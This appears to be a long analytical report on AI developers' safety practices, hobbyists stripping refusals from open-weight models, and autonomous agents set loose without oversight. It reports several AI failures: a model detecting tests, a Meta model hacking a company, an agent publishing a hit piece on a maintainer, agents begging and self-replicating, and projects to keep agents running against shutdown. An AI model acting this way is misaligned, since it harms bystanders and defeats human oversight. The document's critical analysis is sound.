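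Meta's written rules had already become stricter in some respects. The company published its first safety framework in February 2025, while LeCun was still its chief scientist. The second version, from April 2026, added loss of control to the catastrophic risks that Meta tests for, alongside hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to a public report with each frontier release and confidential channels for staff to report violations. It gives Wang, as chief AI officer, authority over releases, although he also leads the team that builds the models.

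Meta applied the new rules to Muse Spark, which it launched on April 8. Before launch, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model without safeguards "high risk". It then added refusals, monitoring and ways of detecting persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

The full results in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* are mixed. The figures below are percentages, and Meta chose the comparison models.

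| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology requests (higher is better) | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Gives in to an attacker who keeps adapting (lower is better) | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent (lower is better) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |

Muse Spark was therefore the best of the four at refusing a plain request about biology, but a persistent attacker had more success with it than with two of the other models. The attack test covered many kinds of forbidden content, so its results do not show how often the biological safeguards would fail.

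Apollo Research, an outside tester, also found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 tests, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. It conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make all the results look credible, and that behavioural tests could not rule this out. Meta would probably have left this concession out if it had only wanted to look safe.

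In July, Meta rated the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, "high risk" before safeguards and released it after adding them (Meta, 2026). On August 5, Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and said that a testing partner had given the model internet access by mistake (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). That explanation fits LeCun's diagnosis of leaky sandboxes. It also shows a limit of Meta's framework, because careful rules about releasing a model don't prevent this kind of incident if a contractor leaves the test environment open.

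Five days later, Meta published Zuckerberg's essay and released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked why Meta thought it could control something far smarter than the models that had just escaped (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in the institute's index came before these events, because the index used evidence only up to June, months before Wang's public warning. At least part of the improvement was real, since the reviewers credited Meta's more detailed framework and its rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risk. Meta may also have gained from answering the survey for the first time.

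### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk has warned about AI for much longer than Wang. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He launched xAI the same year, saying that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Someone who believes this may expect an AI with the right personality to be safe, and may see less need for a large team to test it.

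The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or had engaged with existential risk. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it could have a team the reviewers didn't see, but most companies would be glad to mention one. xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but includes no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses one. The company had also published no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

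The best-known failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot, have involved offensive or abusive content, and none came close to a catastrophe. They are still evidence about how the company checks its work:

- In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review of every change and monitor Grok around the clock.
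- In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day and did not publish a safety report on it until August.
- Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs on the social network X. xAI first limited image generation to paying customers. Only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation did X announce that it would stop such edits of real people.

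The second failure is the most telling because xAI had promised better checks two months earlier, and a bad change still reached the public. A company that cannot reliably review a few lines of instructions is unlikely to catch subtler problems in a frontier model. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. The takeover gave xAI more money but has not visibly improved its safety, and xAI's grade fell from D to F between December and July.

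### Belief and practice compared

Disbelief in catastrophic risk does not seem to be the main cause of carelessness, since xAI's leader professes concern about that risk and xAI is not among the most careful developers. The table below sorts companies by what their leaders say about catastrophic risk and by how much care outsiders can see, relative to the rest of the industry.

| | More care than most | Little visible care |
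|---|---|---|
| **Leaders warn of catastrophe** | Anthropic | xAI |
| **Leaders dismiss it or play it down** | No clear case; Meta in early 2026 comes closest | Mistral |

Nvidia sells safety tools, but it does not belong in the empty space because its main business is supplying other developers. Meta fits only loosely, because its D+ is a poor grade and Zuckerberg objects to pessimism more than he denies the danger.

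xAI shows that professing belief in the danger is not enough. Meta shows that a company can improve its practices without its chief executive becoming an alarmist. But the lack of any clear case of a dismissive company taking great care suggests that belief does matter, perhaps because few people will pay for protection against something they consider impossible. The evidence is thin. The index rewards companies for acknowledging extreme risks, which makes a careful dismisser harder to find, and the three leading companies also have more money and more capable models than most. Leaders' public statements may not match their private opinions either.

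A leader's beliefs also affect how much blame they deserve. LeCun and Mistral's Arthur Mensch may be wrong to deny the risk, but they are not knowingly taking it. Musk says the danger is real, so it is reckless for him to release powerful models with weak precautions unless he has a good justification, such as evidence that xAI makes the race safer.

A more useful predictor may be whether anyone can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, since a company without that check depends heavily on its leaders' judgment. Even the better companies do poorly by this standard. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently. At Meta, the head of AI development decides whether to release a model.

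### What holds large firms back

Large firms have enough money to pay damages, so lawsuits should influence them more than startups. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. Other families have since sued OpenAI and Google. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and California's case over the Hugging Face break-in is still undecided.

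Regulators can act sooner. They forced changes to Grok within weeks, and the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. But regulators may share the industry's doubts about catastrophic risk. In September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and he once phoned Huang during a presentation to say much the same. However, two members of Congress, one from each party, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency. After Meta's model hacked another company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg to warn about using unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even for testing.

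Corporate customers want agents that stay within their limits, which gives even a sceptical supplier a reason to invest in control. In September, Nvidia launched a safety platform with two parts. OpenShell restricts the files, networks and passwords that an agent can reach, and Sentry runs on separate processors and can quarantine an agent that tries to get out. Nvidia said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, though nobody has tested that claim. Customers can also weaken that incentive. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract within days of the Hitler episode, and Anthropic lost one because it insisted on restrictions.

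Employees can embarrass a company by resigning. Jacob Coxon drew worldwide attention when he left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Dario Amodei later set out a plan for more responsible development, and Sam Altman promised to match its offer of deep access for independent evaluators, though Coxon's resignation may not have prompted either move. But employees often side with their leaders. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after its board dismissed Altman, and the board brought him back within days. Companies can also discourage dissent. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

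Shareholders have done little to restrain these leaders. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and Musk controls SpaceX, so other investors cannot remove either of them for taking risks. Nvidia's shareholders could overrule Huang, but they profit from the same chip sales he does.

Commercial secrecy has probably done more to keep outsiders from obtaining strong models. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is worth protecting from competitors, whatever its owner thinks about the risk of extinction. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept those of Muse Spark private. This incentive weakens as a model ages, though the model may still be dangerous. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of its best model from the previous year, and Musk said the successor's weights would follow in about six months.

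## Hobbyists who strip safeguards from open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control over what the model refuses. Hobbyists make uncensored versions that answer requests the original would refuse, and share them for free. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the refusals at only about $1,200, even for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is far too large for most home computers.

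### The community

Most of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched the site for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 the site had more than two million models, including 8,608 such repositories, each of which usually holds one model. They came from 1,303 accounts, most of which seem to belong to individuals and small teams.

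A few accounts get most of the downloads. The largest account hosted 1,593 of the repositories, and the five most popular had 60.6% of all downloads. The study's abstract gives that share to the top 5% of accounts (about 65), but this seems to be a mistake, because the detailed results show that the top 20 alone had 85.8%. Many of the leading accounts mainly repackage models, including other people's, to run on ordinary computers. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

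The number of uncensored models has grown quickly since 2024, though the total depends on what one counts. In 2024 Hugging Face listed about 600 models labelled "abliterated", a common name for one kind of uncensored model, and in 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By late September 2026, 8,159 models had that word in their names (Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*). A search a year earlier found 8,608, but that figure is not comparable with the other two because the search also used broader terms such as "roleplay" and so probably picked up many models made for interactive fiction. All the counts include repackaged copies of the same model.

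Nobody knows how many people use these models. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) reports more than 22 million downloads in 30 days for about 6,000 of them. That would be a steep rise, since the 2025 study found 43 million downloads over the models' whole history. But ThreatDown sells protection against cybercrime, its announcement does not explain how it got the figure, and one user can account for many downloads. A rented computer may download a new copy of a model every time it starts, so a thousand such machines restarting every hour would produce 720,000 downloads in 30 days with no new users.

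### What uncensored models will do

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. One unaltered model, from DeepSeek, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Bigger models were not consistently more or less compliant after alteration, so a hobbyist with a modest computer can get a model that complies with most unsafe requests.

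But the 80% figure is a poor measure of danger. The requests included instructions for making methamphetamine and a script for defrauding the elderly, but also a poem praising Tibetan independence and advice on organising a strike in Shenzhen. The study drew on both Chinese and European rules to decide what was unsafe, and many people would think a model should write the poem. It also counted partial answers as compliance and did not check whether the answers would work.

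Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents a newer benchmark, focused on violence, that the London non-profit built and paid for itself. It tested 27 models with almost 2,500 questions based on ways terrorists use AI. Around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Two of the models were uncensored builds, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

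The ordinary models did not do very well either. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest, and two Mistral models ranked at the bottom with the two uncensored builds.

These results affect how much blame hobbyists deserve for what people do with their models. A terrorist who is willing to lie can already get a lot of help from a model that still has its refusals. An uncensored version removes the need to lie, and if it runs on the terrorist's own computer, nobody else can see the questions. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, worries more about the tone of the replies. He told NPR that some uncensored models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, which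 might encourage a lonely person to go further.

The benchmark's testers have so far covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list, and they asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. Tech Against Terrorism therefore regards its figures as a minimum. This is reasonable for ordinary models, which often give in to a persistent user, but the figure can't rise for a model that already complies with everything. Two builds are also too few to represent thousands. And a model can agree to help with an attack while knowing too little to be useful, so the 100% compliance rate shows that the safeguards were gone but not how dangerous the model was.

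### The case for removing refusals

People who run models at home value their privacy and independence. Vonk, who often argues for local models, points out that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Any open-weight model has these benefits even with its refusals in place, so hobbyists who remove the refusals need a further argument. They usually argue that models refuse too much.

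Hobbyists who strip safeguards have a good example in the break-in at Hugging Face. Closed models rejected logs of the attack because the logs contained malicious commands, so the staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes this as a problem of ownership, since the company held evidence of an attack on its own systems but needed a supplier's permission to analyse it. But OpenMined calls GLM-5.2 an open-weight model and mentions no alteration, so the episode supports publishing weights more than it supports removing refusals.

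Uncensored models have other respectable uses. Security researchers test defences with them, and Hunter suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Guézennec, who teaches courses on AI in France, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show students what safety training changes. Several people on X, however, said they used such models to generate pornography.

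Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, compares AI to a search engine and considers criminal use unavoidable because AI is a tool. He also finds it intellectually stifling that a handful of companies decide what everyone else may ask. His main argument, which he made to NPR, is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

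Anthropic gives approved organisations a version of its best model with some protections lifted, while the public gets the restricted one. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

But Seger's argument is about open weights, and removing refusals strengthens it less than Weidmann suggests. A newspaper or an opposition party can already do nearly all its work with an ordinary open-weight model. The powerful can download uncensored models too, and they have far more computers to run them on, as well as closed models that are months ahead. The extra answers an uncensored model gives about weapons or break-ins would do little to help a citizen stand up to a government, but they could greatly help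 someone who wants to hurt people. Weidmann's argument is stronger for political speech, because a model trained to suit a government may refuse to criticise it. A hobbyist could remove those refusals and keep the ones about weapons.

The other reply is about who gets the models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the results to everyone. He calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). His distinction mattered more when removing refusals took expert knowledge. Free programs now automate most of the process, so a ready-made download saves a criminal perhaps an afternoon, although large models still cost money to alter and impulsive people may not bother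 to do it themselves.

Unlike a search result, a model cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. If it turns out to be much better at designing pathogens than anyone realised, the hobbyists who shared the uncensored version can only delete their own copies. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped to establish how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the work.

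### How much hobbyists are at fault

Hardly any hobbyists are malicious, as far as anyone can tell. Someone who alters a small model to write horror stories at home is not careless, because the model can't do much damage and nobody else gets a copy. But if they share the model, the danger depends on what strangers do with it.

A person who shares a small uncensored model can be practically certain that somebody will use it for fraud or harassment. Sharing it is reckless with respect to those crimes unless the benefits justify it, but it creates no serious risk of catastrophe. Sharing an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 after the warnings about its hacking abilities would be much riskier. People who routinely strip the safeguards from each new model without checking what it can do are careless. Their habit may be harmless for years and then become dangerous when a developer publishes a more capable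 model.

Some uploaders know more about the risk. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 that its makers said was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests. The makers cannot claim that they never thought about misuse, and offering the model to anyone looks reckless. Its stated purpose does not prove malice, because companies pay people to attack their own systems.

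A hobbyist might reply that somebody else would have published the same model anyway. This is often right, for the reason behind the unilateralist's curse, which is that only one of the many people able to act has to do so. Suppose a dangerous model comes out and each of the 1,303 accounts in the 2025 study has a one in a thousand chance of sharing an uncensored version. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.999^1303, or about 73%. If each has a one in a hundred chance, that figure rises to over 99.99%. Persuading hobbyists to be more responsible would therefore achieve little unless it persuaded almost all of them. A developer who publishes a model's weights should also expect an uncensored version to follow, and can fairly be held responsible for that.

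### The models available to hobbyists

Hobbyists can only alter models that somebody else has trained, and the ones that fit on home computers are well behind the best. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 160 gigabytes, nearly seven times the 24 gigabytes of memory on a top gaming graphics card. Casual users therefore can't run the strongest uncensored models at home, but anyone can rent a bigger computer.

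Companies have also begun to run uncensored models for their customers. In October 2025 only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, was uncensored. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a start-up launched an uncensored model based on GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. The model is aimed at developers who find the precautions on models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 excessive. The start-up says it still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was appalled that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. In August the Trump administration introduced voluntary safety checks for new models, but these do not apply to open ones.

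A lack of capable open-weight models no longer offers much protection against hacking. Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome. Vonk reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its refusals.

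Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by October 6, more than a month after the model's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but a month is a short time to plan an attack and trace it, and when criminals run a model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they do with it. Criminals' use of other uncensored models is better documented.

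### Damage to the model

Altering a model's weights can damage its other abilities. In the 2025 study, about 3% of the altered models' responses were empty or nonsensical, compared with none of the unaltered models' responses. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* still concludes that people can have a model that is both capable and compliant.

This goes further than the test supports, because the study recorded only whether the models complied, not whether they could still solve hard problems, and a fluent answer can be wrong. Errors hardly matter in a fraudulent email, since the fraudster can read it and correct them. But somebody following a long laboratory procedure may not notice an error until the procedure fails, and a slight loss of accuracy at each step would add up. If a model gets each of 50 necessary steps right 99% of the time and the user can't spot its mistakes, the whole procedure comes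 out right 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. No one has established that alteration causes a loss of this size, and better methods may reduce any loss, so it would be unwise to rely on it for protection.

### Platform rules

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material. The company can remove models and suspend accounts. But a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, and the company decides doubtful cases one by one without stating its criteria.

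Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing uncensored models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found the same creator still offering another uncensored GLM-5.3, behind a form that asked users to accept some conditions. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others up. Nvidia had bought the site by then, so these decisions now rest with a company whose chief executive dismisses the idea of AI ending humanity as nonsense.

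A stricter platform could reduce downloads, because a few accounts supply most of them. Removing the top five accounts would have cut off 60% of downloads in 2025, at least for a while. The Chinese government already regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a rival site. Tech Against Terrorism thinks controls on distribution and better testing would be a more proportionate response than banning open models.

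Determined users would find uncensored models elsewhere if Hugging Face removed them. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025, its users organised a campaign to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Weidmann is already working to keep his program available if Hugging Face takes uncensored models down. Platform rules are still useful because they can keep uncensored models away from people who are merely curious or impulsive, but they will not stop a patient group that wants one.

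### Developers' choices before release

A developer has more influence before it publishes the weights than anyone has afterwards. Refusal training makes a model withhold dangerous information but doesn't remove it, so the information is still there when a hobbyist strips out the refusals. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Early research suggests that when material on biological weapons is filtered out, a model less often gives information that could help someone make one, according to WYSU.

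Filtering probably works best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised. A model can write good software without training on texts about how to make a biological virus more contagious. It is much harder to train a model to program well without also teaching it to attack software, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Filtering can also remove biology that is useful in medicine. Most hobbyists would have no reason to put the missing knowledge back, but a skilled group that wanted a weapon could do so by training the model on scientific papers or giving it the papers to read.

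Developers can also test a model before deciding whether to publish it. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks, then released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and pass it on. Some other licences forbid harmful uses, but ADL's *Safety Divide* notes that developers often cannot enforce these terms. The tests would have been more informative if Z.ai had removed the model's refusals and measured what it could do without them, since hobbyists were bound to remove them anyway. If a model is too dangerous without its refusals, the only dependable precaution is to keep the weights private, and that works only until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

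## People who deliberately set autonomous agents loose

An autonomous agent can act for weeks on a single instruction, while an uncensored model acts only when somebody sends it a request. Some people deliberately start an agent with broad powers and a standing goal, then stop supervising it. Others do the same without ever having the means or the wish to supervise it. Programmers ordinarily give an agent a task, check the result and close the program, and researchers running a sanctioned experiment confine the agent and watch it. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident, because OpenAI believed it had confined its agents.

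Setting an agent loose is a matter of degree. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small company whose owner gave an AI model a prepaid card with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. Nobody approves the model's decisions, but it works only in a few scheduled sessions a day, and it has rules against spam and against posing as a person. If it goes wrong, it will probably do little damage. The agents that have caused trouble had fewer limits.

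### ChaosGPT

In 2023 somebody gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly prompts a language model so that it works towards a goal in steps. Auto-GPT normally asked for its user's permission to proceed. According to Gridinsoft's *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination*, ChaosGPT's creators switched on a "continuous mode" that skipped these requests, although Auto-GPT's developer had warned that the mode was "potentially dangerous".

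ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent told to destroy humanity, looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other agents and posted on Twitter. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* appeared, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets on an account with 19 followers. It used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, so OpenAI could have cut it off. But it failed mainly because GPT-3.5 was far too weak for the task. The creators posted a video of the attempt on YouTube, which suggests that they wanted an audience and didn't mean the instruction seriously. With a capable enough model, the same instruction would be dangerous even if nobody meant it.

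### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw, a free agent program from late 2025, made it much easier to leave an agent running. By early February 2026, hundreds of thousands of agents had joined Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) described agents starting a religion and plotting to overthrow humans, but also people sneaking onto the site to pose as AIs.

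George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle on Moltbook was "mostly performative" and partly faked. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of the activity. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone. But Chalhoub also warned that if 770,000 "toy agents" could cause such chaos, agents in charge of financial transactions might cause much more.

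Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook* (2026) points out that OpenClaw ran mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so either company could have stopped a large share of the agents, without their owners' consent, by refusing the agents' requests. Some enthusiasts wanted to make agents harder to stop. MoltBunker, a project that appeared on January 30, advertised itself as a "bunker for AI bots who refuse to die". It promised a network of computers, with nobody in charge, on which agents could clone themselves by copying their instruction files. *The rise of Moltbook* counts it among projects that are hard to classify as either a security threat or a financial grift, and there is no evidence that it worked as advertised.

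### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One OpenClaw agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that low-quality submissions from AI agents were taking up so much of the volunteers' time that the volunteers required a human who understood the code to take part in each one. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. According to The Decoder, about a quarter of the people who commented on the attack sided with the agent.

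Rathbun's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh examines the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect anyone else. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

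OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called a soul document, which the agent can edit. Rathbun's soul document contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. Nobody knows how much of the file the operator wrote and how much the agent added.

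Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published long posts faster than a person could have written them. This is strong evidence against a human author, but much weaker evidence against an operator who typed one line telling the agent to retaliate. The case for autonomy therefore depends a good deal on the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their own part.

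If the operator's story is true, they were careless to give the agent those instructions and stop paying attention, and reckless to leave it running once the attack was public. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, became inactive.

### Automaton

Rathbun's operator could have turned the agent off at any time, but Conway Research's "automaton" is meant to need no operator. On February 17, 2026, its creator, Sigil Wen, announced that he had built the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human, according to CryptoRank. Each automaton has a cryptocurrency wallet, which it uses to rent servers and pay for a model's answers. If it cannot pay, it "stops existing," according to Conway Research's *Automaton*. It is supposed to find something to sell, rewrite its own code and switch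 to better models as they appear. If it makes enough profit, it can start "child" agents with their own wallets and some initial money.

BestHub's *Automaton* reports that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days, though a registration shows only that somebody started an agent. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Wen's posts drew nearly six million views and that the total value of a speculative token named CONWAY briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. None of these figures shows that even one automaton covered its own costs, let alone created child agents that made a profit.

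The automatons were also less independent than Wen suggested. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can copy the agents' code, but the agents rent their computing through Conway Cloud, for which Wen wrote that he had bought more servers. He is therefore still a human operator of a sort, and he could switch the servers off. The program also logs every change an automaton makes to itself, which helps a creator who reads the log but doesn't stop a bad change from taking effect.

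The idea is older than Wen's project. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents on a blockchain create more agents with little human oversight. The interest was partly scientific, because simulations of evolution inside a closed computer system tend to stall after a first burst of novelty, and some researchers think a system open to the outside world might not. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, an online essay, calls it "mildly concerning" that an industry could form around commercialising rogue AI with so little fuss.

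### iLands

The most visible case of September 2026 was a flood of begging emails. On iLands, a platform for AI agents, people start agents that have to earn "tokens" to keep running. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote in a post reproduced in Smith (2026) that 1,000 tokens cost about $1 in computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of 230 a day. At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would last 13 to 43 days.

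The agents wrote to journalists, lawyers and academics, offering services nobody had requested, such as checking an article's facts for $20. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, says he received about 40 emails in a week. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembled a child. Yun had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me".

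Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human organising the emails. If so, the agents begged without being told to. They needed money, had email accounts and could write a moving appeal. iLands then added an unsubscribe option and began reviewing how often its agents could contact people.

Tang also said that iLands had more than 27,000 agents and that only 173, or 0.6%, had run out of tokens. This is weak evidence that the agents were supporting themselves, because Tang admitted that the company was covering much of the cost, and agents less than two weeks old would rarely have had time to run out. At his rates, the agents were using about $6,200 of computing a day.

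### Why people do it

Rathbun's operator acted out of curiosity, and ChaosGPT's creators seem to have wanted to create a spectacle. Money is another motive, though the people who profit are not always the ones who set the agent loose. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of Shambaugh's story going viral, and Shambaugh suspects opportunists unconnected to the agent.

Wen and Tang also appeal to the agents' freedom. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen argues that an AI cannot be truly autonomous while a human has to approve its payments. Tang says iLands did not invent scarcity, since electricity and computing cost money anyway, and that the goal is to give agents "a real shot at developing and creating on their own". But making agents' existence depend on sales is an odd way to help them if they have interests, and if they have none, only people can gain from setting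 them free.

The market would not weed out all the bad agents, because an agent can make money through fraud as well as by doing something useful. A design can also spread by copying even if nearly all the agents that use it fail. If one in a thousand of the 18,000 registered automatons broke even, 18 would survive, and their copies would inherit whatever had made the money.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum who favours defensive technology, answered Wen with "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He objected to lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI. When people check an agent's work less often, it can build on a mistake before anyone catches it, and if they never check, they may learn of the mistake only from its victims. Buterin helped to create the kind of technology that automatons use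 to make payments, so his objection is unlikely to come from hostility to decentralisation. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* warns that people could also lose influence gradually as such agents take over economic activity, even if none of them rebels.

### What an agent would need to survive

To outlast efforts to shut it down, an agent would need money or some other way of getting computing power, copies of itself in several places, and a model it could run without anyone's permission. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the problem in a similar way when they tested five frontier models in 2025. The models could do many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

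Today's agents are weakest at earning money. The business in *Running Unattended* had made nothing by the end of its second day, which proves little, but another AI-run business described in its log still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Computing is easier to get, because an agent with a funded wallet can rent it. An agent can also easily copy its instructions, since a soul document is a short text file, but the copy still depends on somebody else's model. To be independent, the agent must also copy the model's weights and run them on the new machine.

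Some models can now copy themselves in tests. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 models and that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, required models to break into the target computer first. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33% of attempts, and some of its copies made further copies. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying an open-weight model rather than itself. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even moderate monitoring would be much harder to attack.

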